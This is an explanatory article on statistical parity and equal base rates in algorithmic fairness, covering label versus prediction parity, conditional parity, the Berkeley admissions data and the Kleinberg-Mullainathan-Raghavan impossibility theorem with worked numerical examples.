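# Statistical parity of labels and equal base rates

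## What does statistical parity require, and of what?

Statistical parity is a condition from the study of algorithmic fairness, which examines how predictions and decisions made from data affect different groups of people. It requires a quantity to be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, so knowing a person's group gives no information about that person's value. The quantity may be a decision, a risk score, or the property that the score estimates, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. If people either have the property or lack it, parity of the property means that the same share of each group has it, a condition called equal base rates. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptional cases in the impossibility theorem about risk scores that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*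 (2016).

A bank might have records of 300 past borrowers. The label, Y, is 1 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted. A sensitive attribute, A, divides the borrowers into two groups. The features, X, are everything else the bank has on file, such as income, savings and length of employment. A predictor estimates Y from X, and sometimes from A as well. The "positive" label, Y = 1, is the one counted and need not be a good outcome. In Kleinberg and colleagues' criminal-justice example, the positive class consists of the defendants who will be arrested again.

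| | Repaid (Y = 1) | Defaulted (Y = 0) | All | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
| Group 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Both groups | 180 | 120 | 300 | 60% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label, P(Y = 1 | A = a), the probability of a positive label given membership of group a. Twice as many people repaid in Group 1 as in Group 2, but Group 1 is twice as large, and independence concerns shares. Label parity, which is statistical parity of the labels, holds when

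P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y) for every value y and every group a.

Statistical parity of a yes/no label reduces to equal base rates. The share of a group that defaulted is one minus the share that repaid, so groups with equal repayment rates also have equal default rates. If the groups' base rates are equal, they also equal the overall rate, which is the average of the group rates weighted by group size.

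Independence also means that the people with any given label have the same group make-up as the population they come from. Of the 180 people who repaid, 120 belong to Group 1. That is two thirds, which is also Group 1's share of all 300 borrowers. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes parity of classifications in the same way.

The equation does not include the features, so two groups can satisfy label parity while differing in income or in the sports they follow, an example the next section returns to.

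### Labels with more than two values

When a label has three or more values, equal rates of one value across groups don't guarantee that the label is independent of group. Suppose the bank separates defaulters who settled the debt later from those who never paid. In Group 1, 60 of the 80 defaulters settled and 20 never paid. In Group 2, 10 of the 40 settled and 30 never paid. The share that repaid on time is still 60% in both groups, but 30% of Group 1 settled late against 10% of Group 2, and 10% of Group 1 never paid against 30% of Group 2. Knowing a defaulter's group now makes it much easier to predict whether the bank will be repaid. With three values, independence requires the groups to have equal rates of two of them, which makes the third rate equal as well.

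The same borrowers therefore satisfy parity for the coarse label and violate it for the fine one. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, define parity for any random variable as having the same distribution in every group, and point out that parity then carries over to any function of that variable. Merging two values of a label is such a function, so parity for the fine label implies parity for the coarse one. The reverse doesn't hold, because splitting a value in two is not a function of the merged label and can reveal a disparity that merging hid.

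Dwork and colleagues measure how far two groups are from parity across all outcomes by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each outcome. For the three-valued label, it is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. They show that the groups' rates for any set of outcomes differ by at most this distance, so no way of combining the three outcomes could produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points. For a yes/no label, the distance is the difference between the two base rates.

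For a numerical quantity, such as an income or a risk score, statistical parity requires the share of people at or above any given value to be the same in each group. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to the open-source Python library Fairlearn, gives this version for predictors with numerical output and mentions a weaker one that compares only the groups' average predictions. The weaker version can hold when the stronger one fails. If everyone in one group has a score of 0.5, while half of the other group has 0.1 and half has 0.9, the averages are equal, but a lender who approves scores above 0.6 will approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. If a quantity takes only the values 0 and 1, its average is the share of people with the value 1, so the two versions are equivalent.

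### Labels, predictions and constructs

Statistical parity can hold of any random variable, so a claim that it holds is incomplete unless the variable is specified. Most authors mean prediction parity, which is parity of a predictor's output. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) defines the criterion as equal selection rates, P(Ŷ = 1), where Ŷ is the predicted label, and then extends it to any predictor R that is independent of A. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also defines it on predictions and lists its other names as demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues use the weaker form of prediction parity, in which the average score over all members of each group is equal, and they keep "equal base rates" for the labels.

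The formula for prediction parity does not include the true label, so an auditor can apply it without ground truth. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, regards this as the criterion's practical strength and the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. A bank, for example, can compare approval rates on the day it makes its decisions, years before anyone knows who will repay. Checking label parity requires the actual outcomes but no predictor.

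Neither kind of parity implies the other. If the bank in the table had approved 150 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2, the approval rates would have been 75% and 40%, even though the base rates are identical. A lottery gives every group the same chance of approval, even if their base rates differ.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, depart from the common usage and apply the term to labels. They distinguish the distribution of a hypothetical fair world, which nobody can observe, from that of the available dataset, which a biased process has distorted. They define statistical parity as the assumption that Y is independent of A in the fair world, so that people from different groups have "equal access to the label". In the dataset, the labels may still depend on A. The assumption is therefore label parity for the original labels, not the recorded ones. This distinction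 matters whenever a dataset contains a stand-in for what its users want to know.

The construct is the quality that a label is meant to measure. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* gives the example of teacher effectiveness, which can't be observed directly, so schools commonly measure it by pupils' standardized exam results. Risk scores in criminal justice raise the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which puts people who reoffend but aren't caught into the negative class. Favier and colleagues cite a US health care study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients were on average sicker than white patients to whom a widely used algorithm assigned the same level of risk. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to the label. The algorithm's designers had used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and the health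 system had historically spent less on black patients with the same needs.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients in one group need intensive care, against 40 of every 100 in another, but that lower spending on the first group leaves 40 in each with high recorded costs. Suppose also that an algorithm flags 30 of every 100 patients in the first group and 35 in the second. Statistical parity then holds for the recorded label (high cost), but not for the construct (need) or for the predictions, which favour the group with the lower need.

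A disparity in a recorded variable is an equally uncertain guide to the construct. Ritov and colleagues discuss an American Civil Liberties Union finding that an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. They object that this figure alone cannot establish that the police target African Americans, because consumption might differ between the groups. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the figure covers only charges, so it gives no evidence that consumption does differ. A charge is also a decision, and it becomes a label when someone trains a predictor on past charges, which is one reason writers so easily conflate parity of decisions with parity of labels.

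### The parity gap

The parity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' label rates or prediction rates. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give an example with ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, so the gap is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is (2/5) ÷ (4/5) = 0.5. Under parity, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is widely used largely because of American employment practice, where a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule".

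With more than two groups, the usual summary is the largest difference and the smallest ratio between any two groups. The online guide *Group Fairness Metrics* computes both for a model trained on synthetic hiring data, which selected about 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 0.12 and the smallest ratio is 0.48. The ratio is almost the same as for the ten applicants, but the difference is less than a third as large. When positive outcomes are rare, a modest difference can occur with a ratio far from 1, so it is useful to report both.

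Kamiran and Calders prefer the difference because it has a plain meaning and is the numerator of the standard statistical test for comparing two proportions, though they concede that one could argue similarly for a ratio. The test is relevant because label parity concerns probabilities, which a dataset only estimates. For the ten applicants, dividing the gap of 0.4 by its standard error gives a test statistic of about 1.3, too small to rule out independence at conventional significance levels. The same gap among ten thousand applicants would be easily large enough to rule it out.

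### From independence constraints to current software

Statistical parity came into machine learning as a constraint on classifiers, and its first users distrusted their training labels. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders and co-authors considered training data from a biased decision process, or from several sources with different labelling standards. A classifier that learns from such data reproduces the unwanted dependence between the label and a given binary attribute, so they looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of that attribute.

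Calders and Sicco Verwer followed with *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), which adapts a simple probabilistic classifier to the same constraint. One approach changes the probability of a positive decision, and another trains a separate model for each group and balances them. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased label and estimates it from the data, so the model contains a recorded label, a prediction and an original label. Kamiran and Calders then defined the gap for both a labelled dataset and a classifier's predictions, using formulas that are identical except that the classifier's output replaces the recorded class. Dwork and colleagues gave the general definition in terms of total variation distance and called it statistical parity, but judged it insufficient as a general notion of fairness.

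This double use continues in current software. Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* covers the observed labels in a training set, and its *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* covers a model's output. Both pages call a value near zero "demographic parity", though the DPPL page adds "post-training". AWS closed SageMaker Clarify, the tool that computes both measures, to new customers on June 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

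The open-source toolkit AIF360 has a single function, named "statistical parity difference", for both label parity and prediction parity. If the user supplies only labels, it returns the difference in base rates. If the user also supplies predictions, it ignores the labels and returns the difference in selection rates. The corresponding function for ratios works the same way. Two analysts can therefore run the same command on the same people and get different figures, because one supplied only labels and the other also supplied predictions.

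## Are two groups that satisfy parity alike?

Label parity compares two groups in a single respect, so groups that satisfy it can differ in many others. Favier and colleagues give the example of the label "sports enthusiast". If men like football more than women do, and women like volleyball more than men do by the same margin, the label can be equally common in both groups. Only surveys could establish whether it is, but invented figures for 1,000 men and 1,000 women show how groups with different tastes can satisfy parity.

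| | Football | Volleyball | Neither | Sports enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 450 | 150 | 400 | 60% |
| 1,000 women | 150 | 450 | 400 | 60% |

Both base rates are 60%, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help you guess whether they follow a sport. It helps a lot in guessing which sport they follow, because 450 of the 600 football fans are men.

### How the choice of label decides the verdict

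A magazine that covers all sports would be interested in the label "enthusiast" and would find parity between men and women. A football club would be interested in the label "football fan", which applies to 45% of men and 15% of women, and would find a parity gap of 30 percentage points among the same people. The three categories can form a yes/no label in three ways, each setting one category against the other two. Only the label that sets "neither" against the two sports satisfies parity.

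Parity for a detailed label implies parity for every coarser one, by the rule that Ritov and colleagues pointed out. The converse fails here because equal sums can have unequal parts, as in 45 + 15 = 15 + 45. To infer parity for the detailed label, an analyst would need parity for every yes/no label that the categories allow, including one for each single category.

Parity for one coarse label is therefore weak evidence that two groups are similar, particularly if someone chose the label after seeing the data. The total variation distance between the groups' detailed labels is more informative, because no coarser label can have a larger gap. For the sports fans this distance is 0.3, which is also the gap for the football club's label.

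### What it would take for the groups to be identical

Two groups are identical, as far as the data go, if they have the same joint distribution of features and label. This condition is group identity, and it is much stronger than label parity. The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

P(X = x, Y = y | A = a) = P(X = x | A = a) × P(Y = y | X = x, A = a).

The factor P(X = x | A = a) is the share of the group's members who have features x, and P(Y = y | X = x, A = a) is the share of those members who have label y. If X is independent of A and parity given the features holds, neither factor depends on the group. Their product then doesn't either, so group identity follows.

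The converse is also true. Under group identity, summing the joint distribution over the labels gives the same P(X = x | A = a) in every group. Dividing the joint distribution by P(X = x | A = a) then gives the same label rates at each x. Group identity is therefore equivalent to X being independent of A together with parity given the features. It also implies label parity, because summing the joint distribution over the features gives the distribution of the label.

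Two groups can satisfy both label parity and parity given the features without being identical. In the sports example, the feature could be the sport a person follows. Every football or volleyball fan is an enthusiast and nobody else is, regardless of sex, so parity given the features holds. Label parity holds too, but the groups aren't identical because men and women follow different sports.

Summing over the features also shows how a base rate arises. It is the average of the label rates at each set of features, weighted by the group's composition:

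P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(X = x | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Two groups can have the same base rate even if they differ in composition, in the rates within their subgroups, or in both. A toy dataset from Favier and colleagues contains 90 men and 90 women with identical compositions: 30 of each sex have a bachelor's degree, 30 a master's and 30 a doctorate. For both sexes, one third of people with bachelor's degrees and two thirds of those with doctorates have the positive label. Among people with master's degrees, the rate is two thirds for men and one third for women. This difference makes the base rates 56% for men and 44% for women. If the rate for women with bachelor's degrees were two thirds, both base rates would be 56%. Label parity would then hold, although a man and a woman with the same degree would have different chances of a positive label at two of the three levels.

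### How a gap of zero can conceal a disadvantage

In the next example, one group does worse than the other at every level of education, but both have the same base rate. Suppose the label is whether a job applicant received an offer.

| | Graduates in the group | Graduates with an offer | Non-graduates with an offer | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |

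Group 1's base rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, and Group 2's is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Graduates have higher rates than non-graduates in both groups, and Group 2's larger share of graduates makes up for its lower rates among both graduates and non-graduates.

The zero gap can be split into a part due to composition and a part due to rates. The composition part is the difference in the share of graduates, 30 points, multiplied by the average advantage of being a graduate. That advantage is 40 points in Group 1 and 50 points in Group 2, or 45 on average, so Group 2 gains 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points. The rates part is the sum of the differences in rates at each level, weighted by the average share of people at that level. Group 2's graduates are 10 points behind and its non-graduates 20 points behind, and the average shares are 65% and 35%, so Group 2 loses 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 = 13.5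 points.

The size of the two parts depends on the standard of comparison. If Group 2 had Group 1's rates but its own composition, its base rate would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, so its lower rates reduce it by 12 points. If Group 2 had Group 1's composition but its own rates, its base rate would be 45%, so its composition raises it by 15 points. The figure of 13.5 points is the average of these two results, and the parts cancel under all three standards.

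An employer in this position could truthfully report equal offer rates, and Group 2's applicants could still be right that people with their qualifications do better in Group 1. Equal base rates therefore don't rebut their complaint. The difference doesn't establish that the employer discriminates, though, because Group 2's graduates might have degrees in subjects with fewer vacancies, and a dataset that recorded the subject might show equal offer rates within each subject.

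Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, make a related split for the predictions of linear models. In their measure, disparity in average predictions has a direct term from the weight the model gives to group membership, an indirect term from differences in the groups' average features, and a term for the interaction between them. Suppose a model deducts 10 points from everyone in one of two equally large groups, and this group's better features earn it 10 points more on average. The direct and indirect terms are then 25 each and the interaction term is −50, so the total is zero. A fourth term covers differences in the spread of predictions, and it can be positive even when the averages match.

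### Equal rates at every level, and the Berkeley admissions

Parity can also hold given the features while the base rates differ. If graduates in both groups had an 80% chance of an offer and non-graduates a 40% chance, the base rates would be 60% and 72%. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for people who label data in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. An annotator who gives positive labels at the same rate to both groups at every value of the features can still produce a parity gap when the groups' features differ.

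The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), examined 12,763 applications. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, 277 fewer women than parity would have produced. Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the shortfall should have been traceable to some of them. Of the 85 departments with usable data, four had a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six had one against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

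The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reproduces the counts for the six largest departments, which give the following rates.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
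|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

Just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which accepted more than 60% of applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) calculates that if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Differences within departments therefore favoured women by about 4 percentage points, while the choice of department favoured men by about 18, which leaves the observed gap of 14. Department A accounts for nearly all of the 4 points.

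Parity given the department held only approximately. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) says the apparent bias disappears once one accounts for department, but the original analysis found a small bias in favor of women. Bickel and colleagues estimated that Berkeley would have admitted 1,433 women if each department had accepted both sexes at the same rate. It admitted 1,493. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand.

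Bickel and colleagues invented a university with two departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male applicants and a third of its 450 female applicants. Each department admits men and women at exactly the same rate, yet the university as a whole admits 45% of men and 38% of women.

Berkeley could have admitted men and women at equal rates within each department and still been unfair. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women who applied to the same department were equally qualified, because they had no practical way to check. If the women were better qualified, equal rates would suggest discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection, which *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) takes up. An unrecorded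 factor that affects both where people apply and whether they get in can make a comparison within departments misleading. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence.

Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a factor and tested whether the data for the six departments were compatible with sex having no direct effect on admission. They found that the data were almost certainly compatible with this. They concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data, since a model with a direct effect could also fit them.

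That near certainty means little, because with applicants spread over six departments in this way, no pattern of decisions could have failed the test. The test can reject the absence of a direct effect only if, in some department, the share of all men who both applied there and got in, plus the share of all women who both applied there and were rejected, exceeds 1, or the same holds with the sexes exchanged. Department C comes closest to having enough applicants, with 12% of the men and 32% of the women. Even if it had admitted every woman and rejected every man, the sum would have been only 0.44.

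### Conditional parity

Label parity and parity given the features are the two extremes of a family of conditions called conditional parity. To define a member of the family, choose a subset S of the features and require the label to be independent of group among people who have the same values of those features:

P(Y = y | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = y | S = s).

If S is empty, everyone is compared with everyone else, and the condition is label parity. If S contains all the features, the condition is parity given the features, which Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal". Parity given the department lies between these two conditions.

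Adding features to S doesn't consistently make parity easier or harder to satisfy. The job applicants satisfy parity when S is empty but violate it when S contains education. Berkeley's applicants violate it when S is empty, come close to satisfying it when S contains the department, and might violate it again if S also contained their qualifications. Ritov and colleagues note that neither conditional nor unconditional parity implies the other. But if S is independent of group, parity given S guarantees label parity, because both groups then average the same rates with the same weights.

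Merging label values preserves parity, but merging feature values can destroy or create it. For example, merging Berkeley's 101 departments into one produces the parity gap in the overall figures.

The choice of features in S can determine whether the criterion is met. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) separates protected features from "legitimate" ones and conditions only on the legitimate ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that a decision maker could game the criterion by choosing which features to condition on, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. Conditioning on a feature that closely tracks group membership makes parity almost trivial to satisfy. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers, which charged higher premiums in mainly minority neighbourhoods and cited a higher risk of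 accidents there. If every neighbourhood contained only one racial group, any set of neighbourhood prices would satisfy parity given the postcode, because no neighbourhood would have two groups to compare.

The department is a more defensible variable to condition on in the Berkeley case, since departments made the decisions and differed in how many people they could take. But parity given the department concerns only what happened after people applied. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's upbringing and schooling steered them towards crowded, poorly funded fields. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied. A university could satisfy parity given the department and still have an applicant pool shaped by unequal schooling.

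### Why exact cancellation is fragile

The two groups of job applicants have equal base rates only by coincidence. Group 2's base rate is 20% plus half its share of graduates, so it equals 60% only if exactly 80% of the group are graduates. If 79% were graduates, the base rate would be 59.5% and parity would fail.

Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that such coincidences don't occur. The assumption is called faithfulness, and it states that variables are independent only when the structure of causes and effects makes them so, and never because separate influences happen to cancel. A simple linear model shows why this seems reasonable. Let group membership A affect a feature X with strength a, let X affect an outcome Y with strength b, and let A also affect Y directly with strength c:

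X = aA + noise, Y = bX + cA + noise.

The total influence of A on Y is c + ab, where c is the direct route and ab is the route through X. The total is zero if both routes are absent or if they cancel exactly, with c = −ab. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that the combinations of a, b and c satisfying c + ab = 0 have measure zero. They form a surface in three-dimensional space, which has no volume. If the three strengths vary continuously and independently of one another, the probability that their values fall exactly on that surface is zero.

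*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes a classic example of cancellation from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, women on the pill would have the same rate of thrombosis as other women, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the pill has no effect. Tests of independence among the three variables couldn't reveal the mistake, because the same pattern would arise if pill use and thrombosis both influenced pregnancy and had no connection with each other. For the job applicants, the corresponding alternative is that offers influence education, which is impossible if everyone graduated before applying.

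Bhadane and colleagues construct a case in which parity given the department holds only through such a coincidence. In effect, a department tosses a fair coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance, so the admission rates are equal, yet changing the sex on any application form would reverse the result. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the department would admit 51% of men and 49% of women.

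The argument from measure zero has a gap because the strengths need not vary independently. An employer that aims for equal offer rates might adjust its standards until the totals match, making the cancellation deliberate. People who expect worse treatment at each level of education might also stay in education longer to compensate, which would bring the base rates closer without making them exactly equal.

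Parity can also hold between different groups without coincidence. Suppose that people first decide whether to follow a sport, for reasons unrelated to sex, and only then choose one, under influences that differ between men and women. The share of enthusiasts would be the same in both groups, however much their tastes in sport differed. The same table could also result if people decided separately about football and volleyball and the totals happened to match. In that case, a small change in football's popularity among men would end parity. We can't tell from the table alone which process produced it.

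### Why approximate cancellation is common

Cancellation is exact only at points on a surface, but it is approximate throughout the region near that surface, which has volume. If a, b and c are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, c + ab is within 0.05 of zero about 5% of the time. In the job example, Group 2's base rate is within 2 points of Group 1's when its share of graduates is between 76% and 84%, and within 5 points when that share is between 70% and 90%.

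Causal researchers face the same difficulty when they replace faithfulness with a version suited to real data. Strong faithfulness requires causally connected variables to have a correlation above some threshold, not just a nonzero one. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies the volume of cases that violate this requirement and finds that it can be quite restrictive even with three variables. Researchers use a threshold because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the true association, as *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. With 1,000 people in each group and base rates near 60%, sampling error alone can produce a difference of 4 percentage points, so a dataset of that size can't distinguish exact parity from a small difference.

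Ritov and colleagues object to unconditional parity because it permits unequal treatment within parts of a population as long as the disparities cancel on average. They say this is rare in practice but offer no data. Exact cancellation is plausibly rare, but most audits only check whether a gap is small, and opposing disparities can easily produce a small gap.

Comparing people within departments doesn't remove the problem if the analyst then averages the results. Bickel and colleagues showed this by changing the decisions at their invented university. Machismatics now admits 250 men and 50 women, which is 50 women too few, while social warfare admits 200 women and no men, which is 50 women too many. Their combined measure of bias, which adds up the surpluses and shortfalls, is zero. The university still admits 45% of men and 38% of women overall, as it did when both departments treated the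 sexes alike.

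## What does "equal base rates" mean in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem?

Equal base rates became a standard topic in the fairness literature after a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of the score replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits this controversy with starting much of the research in the field. Both sides' figures were correct. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that no score could have satisfied both sides unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups had equal base rates.

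### The model

Kleinberg and colleagues describe each person by a feature vector, σ, which contains all the information about them available to the scoring procedure. Among people with feature vector σ, a fraction p_σ have the positive label. The procedure can use this fraction, but it can't distinguish the positive people from the others with the same feature vector. Each person also belongs to one of two groups, and some feature vectors may be more common in one group than in the other.

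The model assumes that p_σ is the same in both groups, which is parity given the features. This assumption doesn't exclude any populations. If savers in one group repay more often than savers in the other, we can split "saver" into "saver in Group 1" and "saver in Group 2". No feature vector then occurs in both groups, so the assumption holds trivially. The theorem therefore also covers scores that use group membership.

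A risk assignment sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that a person in the bin has the positive label. People with the same features can go to different bins, but only at random, because the procedure uses only their features. A yes/no classifier is the special case with two bins.

Suppose a bank has two groups of 400 borrowers and knows only whether each borrower had savings. In both groups, 90% of savers and 10% of non-savers repaid, so the bank gives savers a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1.

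| | Savers (score 0.9) | Non-savers (score 0.1) | Base rate | Average score of those who repaid | Average score of those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200, of whom 180 repaid | 200, of whom 20 repaid | 50% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Group 2 | 100, of whom 90 repaid | 300, of whom 30 repaid | 30% | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The theorem concerns three conditions on a risk assignment:

- Calibration within groups: in each bin with score v, a share v of each group's members has the positive label.
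- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive label have the same average score in both groups.

Without calibration, a lender would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the borrower's group. The balance conditions reflect the idea that people who turn out to behave the same way should get similar scores on average. ProPublica complained about balance, and the reply addressed calibration.

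The bank treats savers in both groups the same, and its score is calibrated within groups, but the score violates both balance conditions. Among people who repaid, 10% in Group 1 had no savings, compared with 25% in Group 2, so their average score is lower in Group 2.

### The theorem and its proof

A risk assignment can satisfy all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates (Theorem 1.1). Perfect prediction means that every p_σ is 0 or 1, so each person's features determine their label.

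All three conditions can hold if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. If perfect prediction is possible, the procedure can give a score of 1 to every positive and 0 to every negative. If both groups have base rate p, it can put everyone in a single bin with score p. This satisfies calibration because a share p of each group has the positive label, and the average score is p for positives and negatives in both groups. Showing that there are no other cases is harder.

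The proof starts with calibration, which requires that if a bin with score v contains n people from a group, nv of them have the positive label. Their scores also add up to nv. Summing over all the bins shows that the group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate, p.

We can also compute the average score from the two classes. Let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Negatives make up a share 1 − p of the group and positives a share p, so

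(1 − p)x + py = p.

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Each group therefore gives one equation in the same two unknowns. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the equations are:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so y = 1 − x.

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3, so y = 1 − (7/3)x.

Both can hold only if x = (7/3)x, which requires x = 0 and therefore y = 1. The table shows how the lines approach each other as the scores improve.

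| Average score of negatives (x) | Average score of positives (y) if p = 0.5 | Average score of positives (y) if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same argument works for any two different base rates. Rearranging the equation gives x = p(1 − y + x). If this holds for two different values of p with the same x and y, then 1 − y + x must be zero, so x = 0 and y = 1.

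These averages imply perfect prediction. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 means that every negative has score 0, and an average of 1 means that every positive has score 1. If some feature vector had p_σ strictly between 0 and 1, it would include both positives and negatives. The procedure uses only the feature vector to assign scores, so it couldn't give all those positives 1 and all those negatives 0. Every p_σ must therefore be 0 or 1.

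If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, so every point on their line satisfies both. The proof then does not restrict how accurate the score is.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) present the proof geometrically in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They plot the average score of negatives against the average shortfall from 1 among positives. These quantities generalize the false positive and false negative rates. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. At the origin the scores are perfect, and at the far end of the line everyone in the group gets the base rate as their score. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so the lines meet only at the origin.

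The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give one sex a higher average estimate than the other among non-carriers or among carriers.

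### How large the violations have to be

A bank might respond by keeping calibration and only one of the balance conditions. Pleiss and colleagues show how to do this by ignoring information about some members of the group with the better predictions. In the example, defaulters have an average score of 0.18 in Group 1 and about 0.13 in Group 2. The bank can raise Group 2's average by choosing 30% of the group at random, ignoring their savings and giving them all the group's base rate, 0.3, as their score. Defaulters then average 0.18 in both groups, and the score is still calibrated. However, the average score of people in Group 2 who repaid falls from 0.70 to 0.58, which doubles the gap between the groups in the positive class from 0.12 to 0.24.

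Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better if the bank can't improve its predictions for Group 1. They find this troubling, because a coin toss decides whose information the bank uses. The method also wouldn't have worked if defaulters in Group 1 had averaged more than 0.3, because withholding information could not have raised Group 2's average that high.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why removing one violation tends to enlarge another. For a yes/no label and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that

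imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)].

The terms on the left are weighted sums of the differences between the groups, with more weight on classes and scores that are common and include many people from both groups. The bracket on the right is Group 1's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives, which is zero exactly when the base rates are equal. Theorem 1.1 follows because, if there is no imbalance or miscalibration, either the error or the bracket must be zero.

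In the bank example, Group 1 makes up 62.5% of the people who repaid and 41.7% of those who defaulted, so the bracket is about 0.208. The original score has a mean squared error of 0.09, which makes the weighted total about 0.019. Withholding information from Group 2 removes one imbalance but raises the error to 0.108 and the total to about 0.023, an increase of a fifth. When Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, those that reduced one violation also tended to increase another and raise the total.

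A small difference in base rates does little harm. If Group 2's base rate were 48% instead of 30% and defaulters in both groups had an average score of 0.18, people who repaid would have an average score of 0.82 in Group 1 and 0.805 in Group 2, a gap of 0.015 that few people would object to.

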